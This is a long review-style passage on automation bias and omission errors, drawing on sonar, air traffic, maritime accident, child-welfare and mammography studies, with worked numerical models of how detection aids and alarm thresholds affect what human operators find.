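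Each participant completed four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day, without naps, caffeine or nicotine in between. Half worked without the aid in the first session and the other half in the second. Everyone had the aid in the last two. Participants rated their sleepiness at 4 on a nine-point scale at the start of the day and at 8 before the final session. A rating of 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay alert.

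| | Day, no aid | Day, with aid | Half past midnight, with aid | 7 a.m. next day, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Correct circles rejected | | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong circles accepted | | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
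| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

During the day, the aid made no measurable difference to the hit rate. The 36 participants faced 180 primary targets in each condition, so the gap between 78.7% and 79.4% amounts to about one target. Aided sessions took 14 minutes longer on average, although the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak.

Fatigue made participants worse at judging their own reports but did not lower their hit rate. The confidence score in the table is the chance that a participant gave a higher rating to a correct report than to a false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that the ratings carried no information. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because tired participants became surer of their false alarms, while their confidence in correct reports stayed the same. Navies use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected mine, so the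 change could waste a ship's time even if the operator finds as many mines as before.

Participants' trust in the aid also declined, but they kept accepting and rejecting circles at much the same rates. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to fatigue. Participants had also seen more of the aid's mistakes by then, and the design cannot separate the two causes.

### Did the operators miss the uncircled mines?

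Smith and colleagues do not report uncued targets separately, and they withhold the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate for security reasons. Readers can still infer something about the uncued targets from the other figures.

In the daytime session with the aid, participants accepted 78% of the correct circles. Since a rejected circle counted as a miss, their hit rate on circled targets was at most 78%. Their hit rate on all primary targets was 79.4%, so they must have found at least 79% of the uncircled ones, whatever the aid's hit rate was.

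Participants did no better on circled targets, so the equal totals make a loss on uncircled ones unlikely. A loss is harder to rule out for the night sessions, when participants accepted slightly more of the correct circles. The lowest catch rate on uncircled targets that fits the night figures is about three quarters if the aid circled half of the targets, and a little over half if it circled nine in ten.

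The rejected circles also help explain why the aid did so little good. An operator who rejects a correct circle has looked at the target and judged it to be something else. Smith and colleagues say the aid circled a high proportion of the primary targets, so rejections must account for most of the misses. These operators seem to have had more trouble recognising mines than finding them, and the circles could only help them find mines.

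The sonar operators therefore showed little sign of the omission errors that Skitka's students made in large numbers. They were trained, could see the whole scan, had ample time and used an aid that made visible mistakes. The aid's circles around rocks may have helped by regularly reminding operators that it was fallible. Smith and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which people found more threats when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing like a threat.

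The data are too sparse to support Smith and colleagues' claim that the aid clearly did not harm detection. Each session had only five primary targets, so one miss changes a participant's hit rate by 20 percentage points. The 95% interval for the aid's effect extends about a third of a standard deviation to one side of zero and almost as far to the other. If results varied about as much between one participant's sessions as between participants, those limits correspond to a gain or loss of around eight percentage points.

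The experiment also cannot show that the aid protected tired operators, because nobody searched without it at night. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that the aid had this effect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, operators without an aid also kept up their performance through a night without sleep. The researchers attribute the sustained performance to expertise and practice.

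The scans also contained more targets than operators usually see. An operator who has already found three mines has good reason to keep looking, but one who has searched for weeks without finding any may start to assume that an uncircled stretch is empty. Participants had little time to develop that habit because all four sessions took place within 24 hours.

Smith and colleagues could run a stricter test on data they already have. The aided and unaided scans were identical apart from the circles, so the researchers could compare how often people found each uncued target with and without circles elsewhere on the scan. With so few uncued targets, the comparison would be imprecise, but it would directly measure omission errors among trained operators.

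### Telling people how often the aid is wrong

Nobody told the operators in that experiment how often the aid erred. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, tested whether such information helps. Seventy people from Dalhousie University in Canada, none familiar with mine detection, looked at sonar images one at a time. Half the images contained an artificial mine. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE".

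The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At its high setting, it marked 45 of 50 mines and gave false alarms on 12 of 50 empty images. At its low setting, it marked 39 mines and gave six false alarms. Both settings were right on 83% of images, so they differed only in threshold. Only one of the two groups learned the false-alarm rate before each block of images.

Participants were correct on 81% of images with the aid on its low setting and 82% with it on high. Without the aid, they scored 70% in their first block and 84% in a later one, so after practice they did at least as well alone. On a measure of how well they could tell mines from other objects, they did significantly worse with the high setting than in the later unaided block.

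Working alone, the participants and the low-setting aid were each right about five times in six. If their mistakes were unrelated, a participant who combined the aid with their own judgement in the best possible way would be right about 90% of the time. The participants fell far short of that. The aid may have failed on images that people also found hard, or participants may have given too much weight to weak evidence from the aid or from their own judgement.

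Even that ideal observer would report fewer of the uncued mines. Without the aid, the observer finds 84% of all mines. When the aid leaves an image unmarked, the observer has reason to doubt a faint shape and needs stronger evidence before reporting it. The observer therefore reports only about 62% of the mines the aid missed, assuming that a missed mine is no worse than a false alarm. The additional misses count as omission errors when results with and without the aid are compared, even though the observer searched just as carefully.

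Knocton and colleagues found that the uninformed group was more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to give more false alarms, while the informed group's threshold barely changed between settings. The informed group also trusted the aid more. Knocton and colleagues conclude that stating the false-alarm rate helps people rely on an aid appropriately. They do not report how often participants found unmarked mines.

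The instructions complicate this because, in the published script, participants in the high-setting block learned that the aid would give more false alarms and might detect "fewer" mines, when it actually detected more. If the experimenters read out that wording, it may have misled the informed group into holding its threshold steady, but the error may equally be only in the article. Either way, nobody told participants how many mines the aid would miss, which they needed to know to decide how carefully to search an unmarked image.

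Mines were also far more common in the experiment than they are at sea. With the low setting, one unmarked image in five held a mine, but if only 2% of all images held one, about one unmarked image in 200 would. Participants therefore had far more reason to check unmarked images than an operator at sea would. Knocton and colleagues suggest telling participants in future studies what share of cues are right. For omission errors, the share of unmarked images that hold no mine would be more useful.

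### Dividing the images between operator and algorithm

Navies can also have operators and software search different images. In *On Human Perception and Automatic Target Recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) tested several ways of dividing the work like this, using data from a mine-search exercise at sea. They measured how well each strategy recognised mines for a given amount of operator effort, and they argue that existing systems could adopt their strategies immediately, at little cost or risk.

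Dividing sonar images between operators and an algorithm works best if each gets the images it handles well. Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, used images from mine-clearance exercises off the Belgian coast to map how hard it was to recognise objects on each part of the sea floor. The map was based on lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly a texture fills an image, and Tellez used it to split the images between expert operators and an algorithm. A companion study, *Underwater threat recognition*, also sorted images by resolution, according to whether a pixel covered less than 5 cm of sea floor, 5 to 10 cm, or more. Both studies report that the algorithms extended and complemented what the operators could do.

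Detection algorithms perform differently on different kinds of sea floor. Navies keep the figures for their own systems secret, but Daniell's doctoral thesis, *Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations* (2015), gives some open ones. With the detection rate set at 85%, a filter that took account of the local sea floor removed 70% of one algorithm's false alarms. It could remove that many only if the algorithm was making many of its mistakes on particular kinds of terrain.

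The choice of images matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 600 images show smooth sand and 400 show rocks or ripples, with ten mines in each group. The algorithm finds 95% of the mines on sand and 60% of those among rocks or ripples, while the operator finds 90% and 80%.

| Arrangement | Images the operator views | Mines found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm searches everything | 0 | 15.5 |
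| Operator searches everything | 1,000 | 17.0 |
| Operator takes 400 images at random, algorithm the rest | 400 | 16.1 |
| Operator takes the rocky images, algorithm the sandy ones | 400 | 17.5 |
| Both search everything | 1,000 | 19.2 |

Splitting the images between the operator and the algorithm by type of sea floor finds slightly more mines than the operator would find alone, with the operator doing 40% of the work. Having both search every image finds the most mines, provided that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's and that the operator searches as hard as before. Omission errors make the second condition less likely to hold. If the algorithm's marks led the operator to overlook enough of the unmarked mines, the total could drop below what the split achieves, even though the operator would do two and a half times as much viewing.

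The split has its own weakness. Because no person sees the sandy images, the operator could not notice if the algorithm began to miss more mines in them.

The San Diego study that R&D World describes instead used software to choose which images people saw. Six people first searched all 450 images and then a subset that the software had flagged as most likely to contain mines. They did better on the subset, but they had already seen those images once. And the improvement helps a navy only if it outweighs the mines missed in the images that the software left out.

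### When the software watches moving tracks

Some sonar work involves ships instead of objects on the sea floor. A submarine's crew tracks surrounding vessels and has to notice when one will come too close. Software can take over part of this work. Air traffic control poses a similar problem with a clearer picture, so it is a convenient substitute in laboratory studies. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task to study what happens when the software fails, in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*.

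In one experiment, 204 students managed aircraft through three half-hour scenarios, accepting and handing over flights while watching for pairs on course to come too close. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which were real conflicts. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve the other six unprompted.

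Students whose software only highlighted pairs of aircraft resolved the conflicts it missed faster than students whose software moved the aircraft. This fits a meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues summarise, in which automation that took over more of a task improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at stepping in when it failed. Software that circles objects on a sonar scan automates little of the task, because the operator still has to decide what every object is. Software that classified objects and cleared the harmless ones would be closer to the version that moved the aircraft.

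Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes to ask about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students resolved fewer of the conflicts the software missed after their workload rose above their own average, and when they were more tired than usual or than other students. Smith's operators, by contrast, kept their hit rate through a night without sleep. They were trained for the job and could scroll back over a scan, while the students had other aircraft to handle and limited time before each conflict. Every student had the software during the scored scenarios, so the experiment cannot show how many of those conflicts an unaided person would also have missed.

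The oddest result was that students caught more of the conflicts the software missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. The group's previous experiment had found that rising trust slowed people's responses and that workload had no effect. Griffiths and colleagues hope that such ratings could one day be used to decide when a system should hand work back to its operator, but acknowledge that the ratings do not yet predict the same things from one experiment to the next.

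## Accidents and records from systems in use

The students and sonar operators in these experiments knew that researchers were watching how they worked, but officers on a ship's bridge have no such reminder to be careful. When an aid fails in service, investigators have to work out afterwards what each person looked at, and they usually do so only when the failure led to damage or death.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

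*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) is one of the fullest reconstructions of such an accident. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the following evening, in clear weather, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

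A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position and passed it to an autopilot, which held the ship to a programmed track and displayed its position on a radar map at the officers' console. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Raytheon, the manufacturer, had designed the receiver to continue without satellites by dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's compass and speed log. This calculation leaves out wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot over the next 33 and a half hours.

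The receiver signaled the change in ways that were easy to miss. It chirped for one second in a chart room behind the console and displayed two small codes, SOL and DR. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read that mark because its manufacturer, STN Atlas, expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank data or none.

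The officers relied on a different alarm. The autopilot calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning whenever the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. While the receiver had satellites, the two positions came from different sources, so comparing them could reveal an error. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings. They kept agreeing as the ship drifted, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far off course the ship went.

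The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land, and comparing the two receivers' positions would have revealed the problem. Near Bermuda, the receivers normally agreed to within a mile. If the drift was steady, an alarm set to sound when they disagreed by two miles would have gone off about four hours after the cable came loose. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. The NTSB concluded that such a comparison might have prevented the accident.

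### What the officers could have noticed

Every hour, an officer read the position from the GPS receiver and marked it on a paper chart. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, yet none noticed the codes until the ship was aground. The codes had appeared many times before, when the signal dropped out briefly, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to them. The captain required the hourly marks, apparently as a check on the system, but the radar map used the same GPS receiver, so the chart and the map were bound to agree.

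The officers also had signs that did not depend on the receiver's screen, most of them in the last few hours.

| When | Sign | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whole voyage | A log at the back of the bridge recorded GPS courses of 197° and 0°, although the ship was steering about 336° | Investigators later used the log to time the failure |
| 5 and 6 p.m. | The Loran-C receiver gave an independent position | The chief officer testified that it was about a mile from the GPS position |
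| 6:45 p.m. | A buoy appeared on the radar where the officers expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer assumed it was the entrance buoy without seeing it; it probably marked a wreck some 15 miles away |
| From 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| By 9:45 p.m. | The next buoy in the lanes had not appeared | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
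| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
| Last 40 minutes or so | The ship crossed shallow water | The depth alarm stayed silent because its setting was zero, as in port, instead of the usual three metres |

The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C is hard to accept. With a steady drift, the two receivers' positions should have been about 14 miles apart by 5 p.m., and investigators found no sign that the Loran-C receiver was faulty. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. Like the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that were never present, the chief officer may have recalled a check he only meant to make.

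The officers, who were in the NTSB's words "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display", made two kinds of error. For most of the voyage, they took the silence of the position alarm to mean that the GPS position was sound, which is an omission error. By the last evening, the second officer had reports that did not fit the map, and he believed the map. That is closer to a commission error, because the map showed a wrong position. He later explained that he had reported seeing the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

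### Why they waited for the alarm

Wiener and Curry (1980) had already described what the NTSB thinks happened on the Royal Majesty. They called it primary/backup inversion, in which people begin to treat a backup warning as their main source of information and stop looking at the source it was supposed to back up. Earlier losses of signal had usually set off the ship's position alarm, so the officers had learned to expect an alarm if anything went wrong. The NTSB found the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet taking off from Detroit. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system to tell them if the flaps and slats were in the wrong position, instead of checking for themselves.

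The GPS had also worked well for more than three years. A few months before the grounding, the company moved the antenna to reduce the interruptions, and the crew complained much less about them afterwards. The officers may therefore have had fewer reminders that the system could fail, which in Parasuraman and Manzey's model leads people to check less.

The case doesn't fit as well with the finding that people mostly miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, visibility was at least 10 miles, and the second officer had two lookouts to help him. Nothing in the conditions suggests that he was busy. But the laboratory sessions in which people with a single task caught nearly every failure lasted an hour or two at most, and the participants expected failures. The mind has more opportunity to wander during a watch on a quiet ship. The autopilot's manual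 contained the warning that, with faultless automation, "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

The crew's long experience did not prevent the accident. The captain had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer for 24, and both had served on older ships without this kind of integrated system. They learned the new system on the job, mostly while it was working normally.

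The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The officers would probably have found the fault within an hour or so of leaving Bermuda if the installer had connected the external alarm.

### USS Stark

Some military disasters only superficially resemble omission errors, in that a crew was watching its sensors and still failed to stop an attack. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed a formal investigation that June. According to the heavily redacted file (U.S. Navy, 2018), the crew knew about the aircraft well before it attacked.

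A radar plane and another ship had been reporting the fighter, and Stark's captain had told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence, to watch it closely. Stark's own radar picked it up at about 8:58 p.m., and from 9:01 a sailor tracked it continuously until the first missile hit eight minutes later. The tactical action officer assumed it would fly past. When a petty officer asked his permission to radio a warning, he replied, "No, wait". The fighter turned towards the ship at about 9:05, and the crew on watch took a minute or two to notice.

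The ship's automatic detection and tracking system for the air search radar was not working. Investigators also found that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles, was on stand-by throughout the attack. But according to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the crew switched it to stand-by only about a minute before the missiles hit.

The main argument for treating the attack on the Stark as a case of a silent aid concerns the ship's Phalanx gun. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, unnamed officials claimed that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in the manual mode that the captain said he was using. If the watch had been waiting for that alarm, the case would be an omission error. But the Navy found that the gun was on stand-by, not in manual mode, and the findings on the attack do not describe anyone waiting for the alarm.

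Other warnings did work. In the Naval Institute account, an electronic warfare technician heard the fighter's radar lock on to the ship. A lookout also reported an incoming missile, but the report did not reach the tactical action officer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp blamed serious command deficiencies and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. The crew had the information and misjudged it, so Stark is poor evidence for omission errors.

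### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The official explanation changed as investigators learned more. In the following days, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reported the military's initial assessment that the base had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. The Intercept (2024) quoted an airman who had served there the previous year as saying that one radar was "broken 80 percent of the time". If the drone did go undetected, the watch team had no radar warning to act on.

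The Washington Post (2025) later obtained part of the Army's investigation, which contradicts that account. About four minutes before the explosion, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen with a ping. The watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land and had the base's surveillance camera pointed at it. Investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The soldiers told them they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

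Under Skitka's definition, this is not an omission error, because the radar did show the drone. It could be one under the definition Merritt and colleagues use, since the crew failed to act on an accurate signal. The radar did not classify objects, so the crew had to decide whether each one was a drone or a bird. They may have expected a real threat to stand out more clearly, but the published findings do not show that anyone took the lack of a label to mean an object was harmless.

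The investigators found other causes too. The soldiers were exhausted, their drills were inadequate, and they were unsure who could order people to take cover. Higher command had refused the base a radar that could better detect drones. The Army has since cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight. It withheld more than half of the investigation's 4,500 pages, so the published account could change again.

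### What accident reports can and cannot show

The Royal Majesty report shows that trained, rested professionals can wait for an alarm while other instruments indicate that something is wrong. It also documents how this happened in more detail than most experiments can, because the ship's log recorded the time the GPS data failed to within minutes. The alarm did not sound because it was comparing two copies of the same error, a fault that few experimenters would have thought to build into a study.

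Accident reports cannot show how often people miss what an aid fails to flag, because investigators rarely hear about failures that somebody noticed in time. Suppose ships suffer 200 silent GPS failures a year, officers notice 190 within an hour, and one ship runs aground. If officers noticed only 20 within an hour, but most of the other failures happened far from land and did no harm, there could still be only one grounding. Investigators could write the same accident report whether officers had overlooked 5% of the failures or 90%.

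Counting causes across many accidents does not show how often relying on an aid leads to omission errors. The NTSB quotes research on 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35, and the most common problem of that kind was crews misusing their radar or not using it. These are shares of accidents, not of voyages, and they include people who used an aid too little as well as people who relied on one too much. Accidents that an aid prevents also usually go unreported.

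Investigators have to judge what people were thinking, often from the testimony of those they may blame. The NTSB wrote only that the officers "may have believed" they no longer needed a second source of position. Investigators also cannot repeat the voyage without the aid to see whether the ship would still have run aground. Ships ran aground before they had integrated bridges, and the classification society DNV began working on bridge design in the 1970s because human error had caused so many groundings and collisions.

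### Child-welfare calls with the wrong score

To estimate how often people miss an aid's errors, researchers need records of ordinary cases as well as disasters. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the staff of a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, who decide which calls the county should investigate.

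In August 2016, the county gave workers a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 from government records on the children and adults involved. Calls above a certain level of risk went to investigation unless a supervisor agreed to close them. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed some workers wrong scores. Most of the errors were small, but some scores were far too low.

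De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the true score was higher and around 30% otherwise. They also sent about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores for investigation. The results of the visits supported these choices. Among visited families in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of those with wrongly low scores later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

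Data from before the tool was introduced in August 2016 allow a rough comparison. Before that date, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have been in the top risk group. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls, and the share was about the same whether the displayed score was right or much too low. If the low scores had caused many omission errors, workers should have investigated less than 58% of the calls that had them. But few calls had badly wrong scores, so chance could hide a modest drop.

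The recalculated scores may also make the workers look better than they were. Case records change over time, for example when the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, the original score would look too low partly because a worker had sent the call for investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the database fault.

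The workers could catch these errors because they had sources that the fault had not affected. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct figures. On the Royal Majesty, the officers' routine check used the same GPS receiver as the map. Their independent sources were instruments they had to consult separately or reports they could dismiss.

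The task also helped, because hotline workers have to decide about every call, including those with low scores. The study therefore shows that people can overrule a misleadingly low score on a case in front of them, but not that they would notice an event without a prompt. If the county had let the tool close low-scoring calls by itself, the workers could not have caught its mistakes on those calls.

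De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to judge calls without a score, and that people hired later might do worse. The researchers are also unsure whether the tool should have explained its scores. Workers who saw the figures behind a score might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

### Mammograms that the software left unmarked

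People who read mammograms (breast X-rays) have less independent information, because the software has usually searched the same images they have to judge. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 film readers judge 60 cases with the software's output and another 19 judge the same cases without it. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers on which the software had gone wrong. The readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those it had failed to mark correctly. This is close to a proper with-and-without test on professionals, although the two groups were different people, and cancers and software errors were far more common than in routine screening. To find out how often readers miss cancers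 in practice because the software didn't mark them, a clinic would have to trace the cancers that appear later in women whose mammograms the software left unmarked, and have other readers judge those mammograms without it.

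## When analysts see only what the machine passes on

A mammogram reader sees every film, whether or not the software has marked it. A military unit that flies drones around the clock may record more video than its analysts have time to watch. Whether the analysts are worse off with a feed filtered by software depends largely on how much of the video they could have watched without the software.

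### A model with 100 targets

In this invented example, 10,000 short video clips contain 100 targets, each in a different clip. Analysts who watch every clip without an aid find 80 of them. A detection program flags 90 of the 100, and analysts confirm 95% of the targets it flags. In a marked feed, they also find half of the targets it does not flag. The same analysts would have found 80% of those targets without the program, so the drop to half represents the effect of omission errors.

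| | No aid | Marked feed | Filtered feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags 90 of 100 targets | 80 | 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 | 85.5 |
| Program flags 60 of 100 targets | 80 | 57 + 20 = 77 | 57 |

In the first row, the flags raise the analysts' success on 90 targets from 80% to 95%, a gain of 13.5 targets. Omission errors cause them to miss three more of the other ten, so they find 10.5 more targets overall with the marked feed.

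In the second row, new terrain or camouflage cuts the program's hit rate to 60%. The gain from the flags shrinks to nine targets and the loss from omission errors grows to 12, so analysts with a marked feed would find more targets with the program switched off. Analysts with a filtered feed miss all 32 unflagged targets they would have found by themselves.

If *h* is the program's hit rate, analysts find 50 + 45*h* targets with the marked feed and 95*h* with the filtered feed, compared with 80 unaided. The marked feed yields fewer than 80 when the hit rate is below 67%, and the filtered feed when it is below 84%. Between those rates, the program increases the number of targets found if analysts can see everything and reduces it if they see only the program's selections.

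The unit might not notice that the hit rate had fallen. Analysts with a filtered feed would confirm 57 targets instead of about 85, but they would see the same drop if the enemy had moved some of its vehicles away.

The result for the marked feed at a 60% hit rate is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Analysts would find as many targets as they would without the program if they caught 57.5% of the unflagged targets instead of 50%, and they might well search harder once they noticed the program missing targets. The model also assumes that the new terrain lowers only the program's hit rate. In the radar experiment by See and colleagues, unaided observers also did worse among scattered trees than on open ground. If new terrain cut the analysts' own hit rate to 60% as well, and they still confirmed 95% of the flagged targets, they would find 72 targets with a marked feed and 60 without the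 program.

The 95% is generous, though, because the sonar operators who gained nothing from their aid accepted only 78% of its correct circles by day. At that rate, analysts using the filtered feed would find 70 targets even if the program flagged 90, which is worse than with no aid.

### When nobody can watch everything

The comparison so far favours the analysts because it assumes they can watch all 10,000 clips. If they have time for only 2,000 and work without the program, they watch a fifth of the stream and find 16 targets.

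If the program wrongly flags 10% of the empty clips, it passes on 1,080 clips in all. The analysts can watch all of them and confirm 85.5 targets, more than five times as many as before. Even with a 60% hit rate, they confirm 57. The hit rate would have to fall to about 17% before the filtered feed did no better than unaided viewing.

Under these conditions, the marked feed hardly differs from the filtered feed. After reviewing the flagged clips, the analysts have time for 920 of the remaining 8,920, so they find on average about half a target more than with the filtered feed, or about two more at a 60% hit rate.

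How much the filter helps depends on how much of the stream the analysts could watch without it. A filter with a 60% hit rate beats unaided viewing as long as the analysts have time to watch less than about 71% of the stream. A unit with far more video than it can watch can therefore gain from a mediocre filter, but a unit that can watch nearly everything may lose from a fairly good one.

This comparison is still unfair in one respect because analysts would not choose their 2,000 clips at random. They would start with the roads and villages where they expected the enemy. If that fifth of the stream held half of the targets, they would find 40 without the program. They would still do better with a filter that had a 60% hit rate, but with a 30% hit rate they would find only 28.5.

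### When people and the program miss the same targets

In the first table, the program's misses are unrelated to how hard a target is for people to see. That is unlikely if the program and the analysts are looking at the same images, since a tank under a camouflage net is hard for both to spot.

Suppose 80 of the targets are easy ones that unaided analysts always find, and the other 20 are hard ones that analysts never find without a flag. As before, omission errors cause analysts with a marked feed to find only five eighths of the unflagged targets they would have found alone.

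| Targets found | Program misses hard targets first | Misses unrelated | Program misses only easy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked feed, program flags 90 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Marked feed, program flags 60 | 69.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Filtered feed, program flags 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Filtered feed, program flags 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

With the better program, a complete overlap removes the marked feed's advantage. The analysts would never have found the ten targets that the program misses, so hiding those clips loses no detections. With the worse program, analysts using the marked feed find 82 targets if the program's misses are ones people find easy, slightly more than they find without aid. They find 69.5 if people and the program struggle with the same targets.

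A designer therefore can't judge a filtering program from its hit rate alone. Two programs that each flag 60 of 100 targets are equally good as filters in this model, but in a marked feed one of them yields 12 more targets than the other. Elvers and ElRif (1997) tested this kind of overlap in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. A person and an automatic alarm monitored a system together, using information that was the same, partly the same or entirely separate, and the sensitivity of the pair depended on how much information they shared. A program that uses a second sensor can therefore help an analyst more than one that checks the same picture.

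### Monitors who look when an alarm sounds

Engineers can make a filter miss fewer targets by lowering its threshold. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed mathematically that the best threshold depends on the person who receives the output. Sorkin and Woods analysed workplaces such as control rooms and flight decks, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. In their model, the person and the monitor are two detectors that receive noisy, partly overlapping information.

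Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this setting is not the best one for the person and the alarm together. The pair may also be limited to a narrow range of hit and false-alarm rates, whatever the person does. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

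Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes the arrangement as two decision makers in series. In a strict series, the pair catches a target only if both the alarm and the person flag it. If the alarm catches a share *h* of the targets and the person confirms a share *c* of those, the pair catches *h* × *c*, which cannot exceed *h*. The person can reject false alarms but can't recover a miss, so the alarm's two kinds of error are not equally harmful.

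Suppose a program gives every clip a score, and the scores of clips with and without targets follow two bell curves of equal width. If the program flags 90% of targets and 10% of empty clips, moving its threshold to miss fewer targets would make it flag more empty clips, and vice versa.

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Empty clips flagged | Targets found by analysts with time for 2,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
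| Set for the fewest errors by the program | 30 | 10 | 29 |
| Original | 90 | 990 | 85.5 |
| Lower | 95 | 1,775 | 90 |
| Lower still | 97 | 2,450 | 72 |

At the setting in the first row, the analysts find only 29 targets and have nothing to review for most of the day, even though the program tests well on its own. It makes about 80 errors in 10,000 clips, compared with 1,000 at the original threshold, because targets are so rare that not flagging a clip is nearly always correct. Lowering the threshold helps until there are more flagged clips than the analysts have time to review. In the last row, they review fewer than four fifths of the flagged clips and miss real targets among the rest.

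The same adjustment would recover some of the targets lost on new terrain. If the hit rate has dropped to 60%, lowering the threshold until the flags fill the analysts' 2,000 viewings would raise the hit rate to about 75%, and the analysts would confirm 71 targets instead of 57. But someone would have to decide to lower the threshold, and the unit may not know that its program has become less accurate.

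These gains assume that analysts still confirm 95% of the flagged targets when a smaller share of the flags are correct. About one flagged clip in 12 contains a target at the original threshold, and about one in 20 at the lower one. If the extra false alarms pushed the confirmation rate below 90%, the lower threshold would yield no more targets than the original. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person and machine together may beat the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

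Their own experiments nonetheless favoured a lower threshold. Student pilots kept a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. They detected conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better with an alert that made four misses and 16 false alarms in 80 encounters than with one that made ten of each, although they complied less with the first. But more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, so even with the alert that made the most false alarms, about three in four warnings were correct. A filter that searches for rare vehicles will have a far larger share of false alarms among its cues.

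People may also learn to discount false alarms. In *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos* (2015), viewers with computer alerts reported almost twice as many false events in their first session as viewers without them. The rate fell just as sharply in later sessions, as they learned to ignore the false cues. The share of correct reports was highest with high-sensitivity alerts, but only after this practice.

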